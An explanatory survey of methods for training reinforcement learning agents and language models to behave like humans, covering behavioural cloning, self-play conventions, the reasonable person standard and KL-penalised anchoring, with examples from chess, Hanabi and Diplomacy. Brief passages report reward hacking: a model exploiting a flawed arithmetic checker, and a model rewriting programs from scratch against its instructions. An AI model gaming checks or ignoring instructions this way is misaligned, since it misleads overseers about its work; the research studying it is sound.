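# Training reinforcement learning agents to act as humans would in social settings

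## Why reward-seeking agents do not behave like people

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and several video games, but they often play in ways that no person would. For some purposes, behaving like a person matters as much as the score, so some researchers train agents to succeed at a task while acting as a person would. This work covers game characters, robots and language models, and much of it concerns social settings, where the agent acts among people who have views about how it ought to act.

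### Basic terms

An agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions. In this field, it is usually a language model or a controller for a game character or robot. Its policy is the rule, normally a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, an agent that finds a used cup in a shared office kitchen can wash it or leave it in the sink. One policy might wash nine cups in ten, while another might wash none.

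The reward is a number that the agent receives after it acts. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual goal, which is to find the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Designers decide what earns reward. They might give the kitchen agent −1 for every cup in the sink at the end of the day. Anything they leave out, such as whether the agent gets in people's way, affects training only if it happens to change the total reward.

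Behavioural cloning uses no reward. The designers record what people did in various situations and train the policy to predict it. Suppose that 100 people use the kitchen and 70 of them leave their cups in the sink. If nothing in the records separates the 70 from the other 30, training maximises 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), where p is the policy's probability of leaving a cup. The maximum is at p = 0.7, so the clone reproduces the proportions of the group. Clones also tend to be weaker than the people they copy, at least in tasks that require planning. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Go, where purely imitative programs had not got beyond the middle expert ranks on online servers, although masters and top experts had played the games in their training data.

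*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) derives a reinforcement learning update to a language model that has the same form as an imitation update, except that the reward weights each example. In reinforcement learning, the examples also come from the policy itself instead of from people, and nothing in the procedure requires them to resemble what a person would have produced.

Language models go through both kinds of training. The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. A model with only this training continues text and does not follow instructions. It may treat a question as a passage to extend, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers, which is behavioural cloning again. After that, they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second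 model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the first model's answers.

This last stage usually penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to keep the model near its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies repeat these steps many times, with fresh comparisons and revised reward models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the same broad sequence of pretraining followed by post-training, and reports paying crowd workers to choose between answers. A language model therefore starts from human writing and moves away from it when trained on reward, whereas a game agent trained on reward alone has no human starting point.

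### What the reward leaves out

In the game Banana Collector, an agent moves around a square arena and receives +1 for each yellow banana it touches and −1 for each blue one. Ho and colleagues trained an agent on this reward and compared it with eight people, who played 80 games in total. The agent scored higher than the people, but it jerked from side to side and turned in full circles, which the researchers describe as unsettling for human players to watch.

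Agents spin because turning quickly is an effective way to find targets and has no downside for the agent. People avoid it because it tires them. To discourage spinning, Ho and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for full turns and for reversals of direction within a window of eight actions. A fixed penalty hurt the score badly. A penalty that grew only once the agent was already playing well brought spinning close to the human level, and the agent collected slightly fewer bananas. In another game, where the agent had to find a hidden platform, the growing penalty backfired. It rose when the agent did well, and the agent stopped looking around. Its performance fell because some of the odd-looking movement had been useful.

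Other agents also score well without behaving like people. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes peaked at 900 or even 1,500 actions per minute, compared with at most 600 for human players, until its developers imposed a limit. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) examined agents that had learned to run to a target in a commercial video game. They were rewarded for reaching the target, getting closer to it, not dying and not wasting time. The agents swung the camera wildly and kept running into walls, but still reached the target in about 12 seconds. A version that the researchers had redesigned to move more naturally also took about 12 seconds, so the usual measure of skill did not distinguish them.

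The difference between reward-seeking agents and people is sometimes easier to see in robots. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated robot hands on tasks such as opening a door, then asked 19 people to pick out the human demonstration from pairs of videos. One agent trained purely on reward opened the door 43% of the time and fooled almost nobody. A more capable agent, which learned from recorded data as well as reward, succeeded 96% of the time by pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. One evaluator complained that it "opened the door rudely". A behavioural clone, trained only to imitate recorded demonstrations, looked somewhat more human than these agents in direct comparisons across four tasks, but it opened the door in only 2% of attempts.

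These agents collected the bananas and opened the doors, which was all their designers had asked for. Reward hacking is a different failure, in which an agent raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to capture. The kitchen agent, which receives −1 for each cup in the sink, could do this by putting dirty cups back in the cupboard.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced reward hacking by giving a language model arithmetic problems and a flawed checker. Trained on reward alone, the model ended up exploiting the flaw. When they also rewarded resemblance to human solutions, the share of problems it actually solved rose from 20% to 60%, with little hacking. The paper also describes a case between hacking and mere oddness. A model rewarded for passing tests learned to fix faulty programs by rewriting them from scratch, although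 it was instructed not to. The new programs often worked, but they would have been of little use to a programmer who wanted a small correction.

### Agents trained against copies of themselves

An agent learning a task with two or more players needs partners or opponents to train with, and using people is slow and expensive. The common solution is self-play, in which the agent plays with or against copies of itself. This works very well in two-player contests such as Go. If training settles on an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own, no opponent can exploit the agent's strategy.

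Cooperation lacks this guarantee because a cooperative task can have several incompatible equilibria. Traffic flows if everyone drives on the left or if everyone drives on the right. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents to cross a small grid of roads. Some groups learned to drive on one side and some on the other. Each group did well on its own but worse when mixed with a group that had learned the opposite rule.

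*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why self-play learns arbitrary rules that strangers would not share. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both strangers try for the full point, they have to guess among nine identical levers and can expect about 0.11 points. They would do far better by choosing the tenth, the only one that stands out. Self-play never learns to choose it, because an agent training with a copy of itself can settle on any of the nine and score the full point every time.

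The same effect appears in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and communicate through a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 when paired with the partner they had trained with, and 2.52 when paired with an agent that had trained separately. In one of the separately trained pairs, the first agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

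Twenty members of a board game club then played with two bots. They averaged 9.15 points with a leading self-play bot and 15.75 with a bot trained by Hu and colleagues' method, which randomly relabels the colours so that bots cannot rely on a private colour code. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, so it was not especially erratic, but playing well with other machines did not ensure that it would play well with people.

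Some evidence of what such a bot misses comes from the card game Hanabi. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how often a play should fail if the player used only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Human pairs failed about 26 percentage points less often than that, because they inferred more from each other's choices than the hints literally meant. Pairs of simple rule-based programs showed no such margin. The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its own system of hints, so the margin is probably smaller for casual players.

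Newer methods have narrowed the gap between how well agents play with their own partners and with separately trained ones. In Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks prepare orders together, self-play agents on one kitchen layout score 172 with their own partner and 36 with a separately trained one. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write policies as computer code and improve them by testing. On the same layout, policies from the model GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with their own partner and 191 with one from a separate run. The tests used other agents and, in Hanabi, bots that follow human conventions or learned from human games, but no live players. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners in many kitchens.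 It scored higher with 73 human participants than the earlier methods they compared it with.

### Who wants human-like agents

Game developers have the most obvious use for agents that act like people. Players prefer opponents that seem human, according to earlier research that Milani and colleagues cite, and a character that runs into walls does not seem human. In shared tasks and on the road, acting like a person makes an agent easier to predict. Drivers need to anticipate what an automated car will do, and Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where the car should follow the existing custom instead of its own solution.

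The same holds for robots that work near people. Guo and colleagues expect human-like movement to reduce accidents and increase trust, but warn that people could use such agents to deceive, for instance by cheating in competitive games. Zhang and colleagues have household robots in mind, and note that people still do chores such as washing dishes themselves.

A second group of users wants agents that can take the place of people in tests and studies. Testing an agent with human participants is costly, and Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, note that researchers increasingly test with clones of human players instead. Chatbot developers similarly use user simulators, which are language models trained to write what a human user would write, and social scientists are interested in simulated participants for surveys and experiments. This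 group's requirements differ from the first group's. A simulated customer who is always patient and clear would be a pleasant partner, but would test a chatbot poorly because some real customers are neither.

Safety is another reason to make agents act like people. Designers cannot list everything an agent should avoid, and human behaviour already respects many unwritten limits. The arithmetic experiment suggests that staying close to human solutions can prevent some forms of reward hacking, though it does not show that agents should copy everything people do.

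### What makes a setting social

The evaluator who called a robot hand rude was watching a simulated door with nobody on the other side, so the agent's success depended only on the door. A setting is social, as the term is used here, when other people's expectations and reactions help determine whether an action is right. Lerer and Peysakhovich's everyday examples include who gives way on a pavement, what counts as polite and how a team divides its work. An agent can't work out the right action in any of these cases from the physical situation alone, however much it practises.

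Other people's wishes matter too, even when the official reward ignores them. In Overcooked, onion soup can be the quicker way to score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained only with onion-soup cooks and then joined a person who wanted to make tomato soup. The agent spoiled the person's plan and was no help as a partner, even though its strategy was better under the scoring rules.

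A driver who takes the wrong side of the road is in danger, so self-interest helps to keep that rule in place. It does not help in the office kitchen, where someone who leaves a cup in the sink saves a minute and suffers nothing, apart from what colleagues may think or say. In this invented kitchen, 70 of the 100 people leave their cups, yet nearly all of the 100 say that people should wash them. If "nearly all" means 95, at least 65 of the 70 are doing what they say people should not do. An agent trained on records of people's conduct would tend to leave its cup, even though a survey of their opinions would favour washing it. Telling the agent to act as a human would does not settle whether it should follow conduct or opinion.

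## Four meanings of "act as a human would"

People who want an agent to act as a human would may have in mind human conduct or human opinion. Some researchers instead mean that nobody could tell the agent from a person, and others mean that the agent does what one particular person would do. An agent can meet one of these targets and miss the rest, so each needs its own definition and test.

### The four targets

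An agent is indistinguishable from people if a judge cannot tell its behaviour from theirs. In the simplest test, based on one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the judge sees one example from a person and one from the agent and guesses which is the person's. The agent passes if the judge is right only half the time.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer version of this test as a reward. A language model judge is given a user's earlier messages, the user's real reply and a simulated reply. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply seems much more likely to be the user's) to 7 (the simulated reply does). The reward is (min(s, 5) − 1)/6. Scores of 6 and 7 give the same reward as a 5, because a simulated reply that seems far more human than the real one has probably exploited the judge.

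In population matching, the probability π(a | s) that the agent's policy gives to each action a in situation s should equal p(a | s), the share of people who take that action in that situation. To test this, researchers average log π(a | s) over human actions kept out of training. Behavioural cloning maximises the same average on its training data.

A model can score well for resembling human replies and still match the population poorly. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to continue everyday conversations. In one version, a model judge rewarded replies that matched the real reply's meaning and information. The judge's scores rose, but the average log-probability the trained model assigned to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4. Training directly on the real replies instead raised it to −1.72. In blind comparisons,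 two human annotators never preferred the judge-trained model's reply to the real one, but they preferred the directly trained model's reply 47% of the time.

Individual simulation narrows the population to one person. The target becomes p(a | s, u), where u is what the designers know about that person, such as earlier messages or games. Designers test the agent against the person's later actions, but a single recorded action is weak evidence because the person could easily have done something else. Wang and colleagues therefore reward any reply that the user could plausibly have written, so they aim for both individual simulation and indistinguishability.

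In norm-following, the agent does what people think one should do rather than what they do. If n(a | s) is the share of people who say that a is the right action in situation s, the agent takes the action with the largest share. A survey can test this only roughly, because a norm is a standard that a group backs with sanctions, and people do not always punish what they say is wrong.

### One hundred cups

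Suppose 100 people share an office kitchen. Of these, 70 always leave their cups in the sink and 30, including Ana, always wash them, while 95 say that people should wash them. An agent that uses 100 cups would then behave as follows.

| What the agent aims at | Cups left in the sink |
|---|---|
| The commonest action | 100 |
| Population matching | about 70 |
| Simulating Ana | 0 |
| Norm-following | 0 |
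| Indistinguishability, if the judge sees one cup | anything from 0 to 100 |

Some people wash their cups and some don't, so a judge who sees one cup can't rule out that a person left it, whether it is clean or dirty. A judge who knew that the agent never washes up could do a little better by guessing "agent" for every cup in the sink and "person" for every clean one, and would be right 65% of the time if half the cups were the agent's.

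The test is much harder to pass over more cups for an agent that decides afresh each time, with a 70% chance of leaving the cup. It leaves the right share of cups for the office as a whole, but each person there either always washes their cup or never does. Over ten cups, the agent would do the same thing every time in only about 3% of cases. To match people over a fortnight as well as over a single cup, it would have to pick a colleague at random and keep to that colleague's habit.

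Simulating Ana and following the norm happen to give the same result. The results would differ if Ana hurt a wrist and stopped washing up, or if the office bought a dishwasher and people no longer thought anyone should wash cups by hand.

### The commonest action is a separate target

Developers often measure human-likeness by accuracy, meaning how often the agent's single best guess matches what the person did. In the kitchen, always guessing "leave" is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws its guesses in the correct 70:30 proportion is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An agent that leaves every cup therefore scores higher on accuracy, although it never acts like the 30 people who wash theirs.

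Scoring by log-probability reverses the ranking. The 70:30 policy averages 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3, or about −0.61 in natural logarithms. The policy that never washes gives probability zero to something that 30 people do, so its score is minus infinity.

Many systems can move between the two targets by changing a setting called temperature, T. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the kitchen agent leaves 70 cups in 100. At T = 0.5 it leaves about 84, and as T approaches zero it leaves them all. Lowering the temperature to make an agent more dependable therefore also makes it less like the population it learned from.

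In chess, this change can make an agent better than any of the players it learned from. *Transcendence* (2024) describes a model that achieved this at low temperatures after training only on games by players below a certain rating. This works because low temperature acts like a majority vote. Players make different mistakes but often agree on the good move, so the vote removes many of the mistakes. It cannot remove a fault that most people share, and in the kitchen example most people leave the cup.

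### Chess models that copy mistakes

Chess is a good place to see how human error makes the targets differ, because websites hold records of millions of games and a strong program can measure how bad each move was. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions of a neural network called Maia to predict the move a person would play instead of the best one. Each version was trained on 12 million online games between players in one band of ratings. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average on the site was about 1525.

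Developers had usually made humanlike chess opponents by weakening a strong program until people could beat it, normally by limiting how many moves ahead it searched. Weakened versions of Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and all of them, including those meant for beginners to play against, predicted strong players better than weak ones. A program can therefore lose about as often as a beginner without making a beginner's moves. The Maia versions matched 46% to 53%, and each did best on players rated close to the band it had learned from.

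Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela, a program trained by self-play. All the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. *Maia-2* (2024), which covers every skill level with a single model, suggests this is because people try to avoid mistakes, so the mistakes they do make are more random.

If chess players rated 1100 often fall for a certain trap, an agent that matches them has to fall for it too. None of those players thinks people should fall for it, and a good teacher would not recommend the move. A chess tutor could still use a prediction of this mistake to warn a pupil. An agent may therefore need to be good at predicting what a person will do without ever doing it itself.

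Temperature also matters. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia versions, run at low temperature, seem to outplay the people they imitate because individual mistakes average out. The strongest version, like the imitative Go programs, plays below the level of the players it learned from, except in very fast games.

Later models predict more human moves correctly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies on the same set of about 884,000 positions of 51.6% for Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2, 55.9% for Allie and 57.1% for Maia-3, which it introduces. No model could reach 100%, since two players of equal skill often choose different moves in the same position. *UniMaia* (2026) adds control through plain-language prompts.

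### Average people, experts and people in a role

Each target depends on which people the designers choose. In chess, the best players differ from average players in more than how often they make mistakes. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely, evaluated them with a chess engine's search, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised move-prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement in log-probability was 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and 22% for those above 3000. Jacob and colleagues had found a similar pattern at lower levels, where a small amount of search helped much more in predicting players rated 1900 than players rated 1100. Strong players evidently calculate in a way that a model of quick, intuitive choices does not capture.

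Records of expert behaviour can also mislead. Carlson removed accounts that belonged to declared bots or had broken the site's rules, which had supplied between 76% and 98% of the data in the groups rated above 3000. An agent trained on the unfiltered games would have learned largely from machines.

Individuals also differ from their group, but learning how they differ takes data. Carlson describes earlier work that adapted Maia to single players and gained four or five percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 games from each player. A newer method needs about 20. In Carlson's own system, adding the player's identity gained only 0.2 points in fast games at ratings above 3000, perhaps because the rating and the engine already accounted for most of what was predictable.

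In social settings, a person's role often matters more than their skill. An office worker is responsible only for their own cup. If the company installed the kitchen agent to keep the room clean, a better comparison is a cleaner, who would wash everybody's cups. The records of the 100 office workers contain no examples of anyone doing this, so an agent that matched them perfectly would still not act as a cleaner would.

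### The reasonable person

Courts have long judged people's behaviour by a reasonable person standard. They often compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, above all in negligence cases, which concern harm that someone caused by not taking enough care. Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that AI researchers should make this standard an explicit goal.

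Rane stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. The standard is also not lowered for people who are less capable. In an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land and ignored his neighbour's warnings about fire. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The man argued that he had not been intelligent enough to foresee this, but he lost. Similarly, Rane argues, an AI system's known tendency to behave erratically does not excuse the harm it later causes.

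Legal scholars disagree about whether "reasonable" describes what people do or what they should do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) lists defenders of both views and of mixtures of the two. It also cites Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1932 that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure".

Ordinary people's idea of reasonable conduct seems to lie between population matching and norm-following. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked people for the average, ideal or reasonable amount of various things. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for what was reasonable. Several other questions showed the same pattern, and Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, reaches a similar view from more recent studies. People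 in the office might accept that a reasonable person leaves a cup unwashed when late for a meeting, although nearly all of them say that people should wash their cups. They would probably not accept a sink full of cups every day.

The excuse about the meeting shows one reason the standard is hard to apply to software. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg gave people fictional legal cases and asked how a reasonable person would differ from the defendant. Participants changed very little, and 95% of their changes were to the defendant's actions. They mostly kept what was normal about the defendant and replaced abnormal things the defendant could have controlled. Courts similarly allow for some features, including physical disability and professional experience. It is less clear what to keep when the defendant is an agent. A kitchen robot does not get tired and may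 have no meetings, so it may lack the excuses that make it reasonable for a person to leave a cup unwashed.

Developers who train on this standard also need a source of judgments. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) gives a prompt for a language model to label an answer "reasonable", "neutral" or "unreasonable" by the standard of a prudent, law-abiding person. There is some evidence that models can do this sensibly. Arbel used about 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three studies of lay judgment and found that models, like people, gave more weight to what others normally do than to costs and benefits when judging negligence. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

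In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people from a sample of 500. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied far less. For example, most models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. On some questions, the models' answers were far from typical human opinion. The median limit on how long the government could detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days among models and 10 days among people. Across all the questions, the models' answers were somewhat closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. A reward based on a model's judgments of reasonableness could therefore reduce a range of human opinion to one fixed answer and favour some people's opinions over others'.

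A stronger objection, from *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025), is that comparing AI with reasonable people sets the bar too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Diamantis would instead call a system negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all people and AI systems doing the same activity. This standard becomes stricter as safer systems do more of the activity. Suppose that people drive 90 million miles with 4 accidents per million, and AI systems drive 10 million with 1 per million. The combined rate is 3.7, so a system with 2 accidents per million passes. If the shares of driving were reversed, the combined rate would be 1.3 and the same system would fail.

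The "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* (2026) is based on whether developers built in specific safeguards, such as a check that an action stays within the user's limits before the agent takes it. It involves no comparison with human conduct. In one of the paper's motivating cases, a personal agent allegedly committed its user to a large sponsorship payment.

The objection is convincing for accidents, and Rane's proposal can accommodate much of it. Rane wants AI held to at least the human standard, and treats that standard as only a minimum for algorithms used by the police. Rane also accepts that demanding humanlike solutions in Go or protein folding would be a mistake, and that a standard from one country may fail in another. For example, a system built in the United States to spot poachers in African parks might flag a farmer who is protecting livestock.

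Diamantis's alternative requires a countable outcome, such as accidents per mile, and most social conduct has none. Leaving a cup unwashed, for example, injures nobody. It is also harder to define what would be better than human conduct. A car that never crashes is better than human drivers, but a car that always gives way at a four-way stop would be polite and still hold up everyone behind it.

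## Keeping an agent close to human data while it seeks reward

Designers need an agent that resembles the people they chose as a model and also does its job. Reward and behavioural cloning each tend to achieve only one of these goals, so many researchers combine them. They clone a policy from human records, then train the agent to seek reward while keeping it close to those records. They might keep it close by continuing to train on human examples, penalising departures from the cloned policy, or limiting which actions the agent can take.

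### Following requests in a simulated house

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained agents to follow typed requests in a simulated house full of furniture and toys. People could ask for almost anything, so no programmed score could cover every request. In one recorded game, a person asked a partner to lift "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red aeroplane. The partner lifted a blue keyboard beside the table instead, which also counted as a success.

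*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) describes the first stage. Pairs of people played 610,608 games of up to two minutes each. One person looked around a room and typed a request or question, and the other responded. The team then trained policies to imitate these records, a method called behavioral cloning. They started this way because rating an untrained agent wastes effort. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater has to watch about 1,000 to find one worth rewarding.

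Raters judged that a purely cloned agent succeeded in 20% of games, compared with more than 90% for people. The best agent reached 57% after additional training, which included a reward for behavior that a second network classified as human. A year later, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) presented a better cloned agent from the same team. It learned from nearly three years of recorded play and satisfied live human partners over 70% of the time, about 75% of the human rate.

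Predicting people more accurately did not always make the agent more useful to them. When the team stopped training at the agent's lowest error on unseen records, the agent did worse with live partners than when they trained it longer.

Cloning also copies people's faults. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* had already noted that imitation alone "does not distinguish between human skill and human error". Its human data included spelling mistakes, clumsiness and lapses of attention.

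*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team added human judgments to get past this. Raters watched recordings and placed about 5.1 million marks at moments when the agent or person made clear progress or a clear mistake. Their instructions counted knocking over other objects as a mistake, so the marks captured some care for the surroundings, even though the requests never mentioned it.

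The team used the marks to train a reward model, which gives a score U(t) to everything that has happened in a game up to time t. Training pushed U higher for the later of two moments if a rater had marked progress between them, and lower if the rater had marked a mistake. The reward at each step was the change in U, so the agent gained reward by picking up the right toy and lost reward by dropping it. Comparing moments within one game also meant that raters didn't have to compare unlike games, such as one about fetching a toy and one about counting chairs.

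During reinforcement learning, the team replayed recorded requests and let the agent act freely, while continuing to train it on the records of human pairs. They also penalised departures from the original cloned policy, but found that only the decision about when to speak needed this penalty.

A recorded person cannot answer questions, so the agent had little chance to learn real conversation this way. The team also tried an early kind of user simulator, an agent cloned from the people who had made the requests. Agents trained with it did equally well with live partners but worse on a set of deliberately difficult requests.

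The final agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, about 92% of the rate for people in the same role. On the difficult requests, this agent, with 71 million parameters, did better than a purely cloned agent with 165 million, so adding human judgments helped more than this increase in size. Another agent, trained on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up.

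DeepMind could repeat the cycle of rating and training. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that when people asked for towers of various kinds, the agent trained only by imitation succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 61% for people. The agent reached 57% after one round of reinforcement learning and 72% after a second. It was then better than people at the task, and so matched them less closely.

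Because raters judge individual moments, an agent may learn to avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when a longer task requires it. In the office kitchen, for instance, someone may have to unload a full sink onto the worktop before washing up. DeepMind's later paper *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) extends instruction-following to many 3D worlds, including commercial video games.

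### A penalty for leaving the anchor

The penalty that played a small part in the simulated house can also do most of the work. Designers clone an anchor policy τ from human data and choose a number λ that sets how much the agent pays for departing from it. The agent's policy π then maximises

Σ π(a)·u(a) − λ·Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected utility, where u(a) is what the agent gains from action a. The second is the KL divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take.

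The best policy is π*(a) = τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is the sum of τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ) over all actions. To see why, rewrite τ in terms of π*, which turns the expression above into λ·log Z minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*, where it is zero. The agent therefore takes how often people choose each action, multiplies that by exp(u(a)/λ), and rescales the results to add up to 1.

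In the office kitchen, an anchor cloned from the 100 workers leaves a cup with probability τ(leave) = 0.7 and washes it with probability τ(wash) = 0.3. Suppose leaving a cup has utility 1, because it saves a minute, and washing it has utility 0. The agent's odds of leaving a cup are then (0.7/0.3)·exp(1/λ). With a strong penalty, λ = 5, the agent leaves about 74% of its cups, compared with 86% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 0.25.

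This anchor reflects the office's habit but not its norm, which is the view of 95 people that everyone should wash their cups. The reward pulls the agent even further from that norm. The designers could instead reward washing or build the anchor from people's opinions, with τ(leave) = 0.05. The table gives the share of cups the agent would leave in each case.

| λ | Anchor from conduct, leaving rewarded | Anchor from conduct, washing rewarded | Anchor from opinion, leaving rewarded |
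|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 66% | 6% |
| 1 | 86% | 46% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 4% | 74% |

Rewarding the right action does little while the penalty for departing from human data is strong, because the penalty keeps the agent close to the habit in that data. An anchor policy built from people's opinions works well until the penalty becomes weak, and then a reward for leaving cups overwhelms that anchor too.

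Jacob and colleagues prove that their version of the method limits how far the agent's policy can move from the anchor. If D is an upper bound on the possible rewards, the KL divergence settles at no more than D/λ. This limits only the distance, so the policy can still move in a bad direction.

Because the formula multiplies by τ, an action that the anchor never takes has probability zero, whatever its reward. This can prevent reward hacking. If nobody in the records hid dirty cups in the cupboard, the agent won't either. The formula can also rule out good conduct, such as washing other people's cups, which the office workers never did.

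Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, so with a weak penalty, the agent can often take actions that are rare under the anchor. Suppose the anchor makes washing a cup 300 times as likely as hiding it, but the utility of hiding it is 1 higher. At λ = 1, the agent is 110 times as likely to wash the cup as to hide it. At λ = 0.1, it is 73 times as likely to hide the cup as to wash it.

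The most familiar social use of this formula is in training chatbots, where u is the reward model's score and the anchor is usually the language model as it was before the reinforcement learning stage. This anchor reproduces common ways of talking, whether or not people approve of them.

### Diplomacy with human players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Players need one another's support to make progress, but only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they have to work out from the moves who is willing to cooperate.

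Self-play alone works badly in Diplomacy. DORA, an agent trained without human data, was better than any person at a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself.

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, applies the KL penalty each time the agent chooses a move. A cloned network generates up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, and a second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good the resulting positions would be. The program then simulates the turn repeatedly, tracking the average value Q(a) that each option would have earned against the other players' simulated choices. It moves each player's probabilities towards τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), rescaled to add up to 1. This is the same formula as in the kitchen example, except that the value of an action now depends on what six other players are likely to do.

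Jacob and colleagues measured how accurately different versions predicted orders in 226 human games, and how well they scored in 700 games against six copies of the cloned policy. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than a similar search with no penalty and also predicted human orders more accurately. DORA predicted only 29% of human orders.

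In chess and Go, adding a related search made models both stronger and better at predicting human moves. The strongest Maia chess model predicted 53.2% of moves by players at the level it had learned from, and search raised this to 54.3%. With some settings, the model with search also won more than 90% of games against the original model while still predicting human moves more accurately.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built a successor called Diplodocus, which uses the penalty during training as well as when choosing moves. It trains by self-play, but every simulated player is penalized for departing from the same human anchor. Another agent started from networks cloned from human data, but drifted away from human play when it trained by self-play without the penalty.

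Some people stick closely to the usual moves and others look harder for the best one, so Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, and with this λ an expected gain of 0.001 multiplies the odds of an action by about 22,000.

The anchor therefore has little direct influence on what Diplodocus does, and the human data mainly help it predict the other players. A kitchen agent built this way could expect its colleagues to leave 70 cups in 100 and plan the evening's washing-up around that, without leaving any cups itself.

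Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. An equal share of the score would be about 14%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. In a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength, the two versions came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

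The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. They are also too wide to show clearly that it is better than an agent that averaged 23% after being trained to play the best response to the cloned policy. The evidence that Diplodocus is better than that agent is stronger in games between programs, where its two versions scored 29% and 28% and the other agent scored 18%.

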